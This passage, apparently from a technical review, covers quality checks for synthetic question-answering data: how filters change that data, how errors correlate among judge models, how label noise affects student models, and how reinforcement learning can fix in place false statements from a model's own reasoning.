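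A check of a filter should also cover the examples it rejects, because some of them may be correct. *PADMÉ* (2026), which generates pairs of AI agents' attempts at tasks with a label for the better one, checked 36 pairs that its first filter had removed. People agreed with the labels of 14 of them. The whole series of filters was still useful, because it raised the share of valid labels from 73.3% to 84.6%.

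A filter mostly improves the qualities it measures. *Achieving Human Parity in Content-Grounded Datasets Generation* (Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) used an entailment model to check answers and another model to score their quality. People then rated 100 records from before filtering and 100 from after.

| Human rating | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Question is relevant to the passage | 67% | 92% |
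| Question is clear | 63% | 67% |
| Answer addresses the question | 80% | 98% |
| Answer is faithful to the passage | 53% | 76% |

The questions hardly became clearer, because neither model checked for clarity. Nearly a quarter of the answers were still unfaithful to the passage after the entailment check. Some of these answers added true information that was not in the passage, which suggests that the generator drew it from its training data.

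Round-trip checks also tend to remove hard questions, because they keep a question only if a second model reaches the same answer. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) notes this problem and tries self-training instead, in which a trained model supplies new answers. A simpler remedy, used in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, is to generate two questions for each answer and check them separately, so a fact stays in the data if either question passes. This raised the student's score by about one point, whereas skipping the filter lowered it by 7.2 points when a model had also written the answers.

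The opposite filter, which removes questions a model can answer, can raise the share of wrong target answers. *pdfQA* (2026), a test about PDF documents, first removes 20.4% of its generated questions for poor quality and then removes those that a small model can answer fully. The remaining questions are harder, but the filter also tends to keep wrong targets, because a model that answers correctly will disagree with them. Suppose 5% of 1,000 targets are wrong and the small model matches 80% of the correct ones but none of the wrong ones. Removing its matches leaves 190 correct records and 50 wrong ones, so the error rate rises to 20.8%. The answers therefore need a thorough check after a difficulty filter as well as before it.

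### Judges that share mistakes

Using several judge models helps less if they fail on the same records, for example because they all learned a birth year in training that the passage doesn't state. Models can share this kind of error even if none of them favors its own output.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors by having judges choose the better of two responses. They summarise a group of $n$ judges as

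$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Their main group had ten judges built on five small open models, with a correlation of 0.206. The formula gives 3.5, so ten votes contained about as much independent evidence as three or four.

Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of records would both be wrong on 0.6% of records if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

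Choosing a different company's model made little difference to the correlation, which was 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Between strong models and the small open ones, it was 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had earlier found more benefit in changing company, because models from the same developer made more similar errors. It also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so the benefit of changing company may be shrinking as models improve.

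Judges' accuracy matters as well as their independence. Adding five weak open judges to six strong ones doubled the independent evidence on one test, but a majority vote of the mixed group was right on 91.5% of items, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The weak judges are more useful for identifying records that need a closer look than for outvoting the strong ones.

Even a different kind of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models built for making decisions, and finds that their errors are correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of one decision model. The human labels may explain part of this overlap, because two judges can both disagree with a label that is arbitrary or disputed. None of these studies tested judges on whether a passage supports an answer,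 so the exact correlations may not apply to grounded data.

The main methods of checking are best at different jobs:

| Method | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample | Finding the real error rate and testing the judge | Small samples give imprecise results |
| Control set | Measuring the judge's errors cheaply | It may contain the fault it is meant to rule out |
| Judges from different families | Checking every record | They may agree on the same wrong verdict |

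If people find 5 errors in 100 records, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. People also make mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used groups of language models to look for label errors in four datasets about factual consistency, and reported rates of 6% to 21%. The most reliable approach is probably to have language models check the whole dataset, then have two people independently check a random sample that includes records on which all the models agreed.

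### How much noise harms the student

The most relevant controlled study is *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia passages to make about 8,000 records with each of three generators. They deliberately damaged about 20% of the records, for example with answers that contradicted the source or relied on outside knowledge.

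One filter compared each answer with its source passage, and another scored the answer's general quality without the source. With the largest generator, at least one of the filters rejected 62.9% of the records. Even if these included every damaged record, they also included more than half of the undamaged ones. Some of these undamaged records had natural faults, so not every rejection was a mistake. In a separate test with human labels, the quality filter passed only 14% to 45% of the faithful answers, depending on the judge, so a high helpfulness score is a poor substitute for checking the source.

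The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter student model on filtered and unfiltered versions of the data. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely the student's answers match the reference answers in wording and word order.

| Generator | Unfiltered data | Both filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.523 | 0.539 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.558 | 0.561 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.573 | 0.576 |

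Changing the generator mattered far more than filtering, whose gains for the two larger generators are small enough to be chance. However, 20% noise may do more harm than the scores indicate, because ROUGE-L is a poor measure of factual errors. "The Halvik ferry carries 210 passengers" has the wrong number but scores 0.83, because it shares five of its six words with the correct answer. The study's faithfulness score, which compares the student's answer with the source by similarity of meaning, could miss the wrong number too. Filtering also left fewer records, which may have offset some of its benefit.

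Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares random label errors with errors made by people or language models, all at a rate of 15%. The random errors often occurred on easy examples, where detectors of unsupported answers would otherwise have done well, so the detectors looked worse than they were. Training on noisy labels also harmed fine-tuned detectors. This matters for a developer who trains a judge on another model's verdicts, although the paper doesn't measure the effect on a student model that answers questions.

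Studies of mathematics disagree about how much noise a student model can tolerate, perhaps because they use different kinds of training. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on written solutions and replaced 25% to 100% of them with completely flawed ones. Accuracy fell steadily as that share rose, but moderate shares did little damage. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes that noise is destructive when the model is trained by reinforcement learning. Neither result gives a safe noise level for grounded data, because a mathematical solution with a wrong result can still contain useful steps, whereas a wrong fact, such as an incorrect passenger number, has no such value.

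The evidence that cleaning helps is better for search training. Thakur and colleagues relabeled false negatives as correct passages, which raised the scores of two search models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on one group of tests and by 1.7 to 1.8 on another. Removing 8 of the 15 training datasets also raised one score by a point, even though less than half of the original data remained, so some of the removed datasets were evidently hurting performance.

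### False facts from the student's own attempts

A student model can learn false facts even when every question and target answer in its data is correct. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) investigates reinforcement learning in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reward depends only on the final answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole response more probable, including any false statements in the reasoning.

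In one illustration, a model gives the correct answer "Mount Everest", but its reasoning first places the mountain in Arizona and then retracts the mistake. The retracted sentence receives the same reward as the rest, so training can reinforce it too.

They trained six open models on questions about stories and on trivia questions. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false statements from the models' reasoning and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. For a false statement $h$, the memorisation score is

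$$m(h)=\overline{a_{\text{after}}(h)}-a_{\text{before}}(h)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the model chooses the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. The first term averages over the later saved versions of the model, and the second uses the last version saved before the model wrote the statement in training.

False statements from rewarded responses had an average score of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for unrewarded false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set. The difference appeared in all six models, so training is unlikely to have simply made the models more confident in everything they said.

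Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. On the trivia questions, scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by an average of 0.08 points. The effect was strongest on hard questions, perhaps because this training method gives more weight to a correct response when most other attempts fail. The effect also lasted through a second pass over the data, and a common penalty for moving too far from the starting model reduced it by only about half a point.

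The models also became less likely to abstain. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the options with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had reinforced the false statement. This rate did not change consistently for false statements that had received no reward.

The models chose false statements from a list more often, though the rise of about five points is modest. Their probability of writing those statements in response to the original question also rose sharply, so the effect isn't limited to multiple choice. It could affect a lot of text, because between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, according to GPT-4.1-mini.

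An audit of the training records would miss this problem, because the false statements don't exist until the student writes them. A developer would have to check the reasoning during training as well as the final answers. Supervised data with written reasoning could have a similar fault if the generator's false starts become part of the target. The study didn't test that, or open-book training, where the student has less need to guess because the prompt includes a passage.
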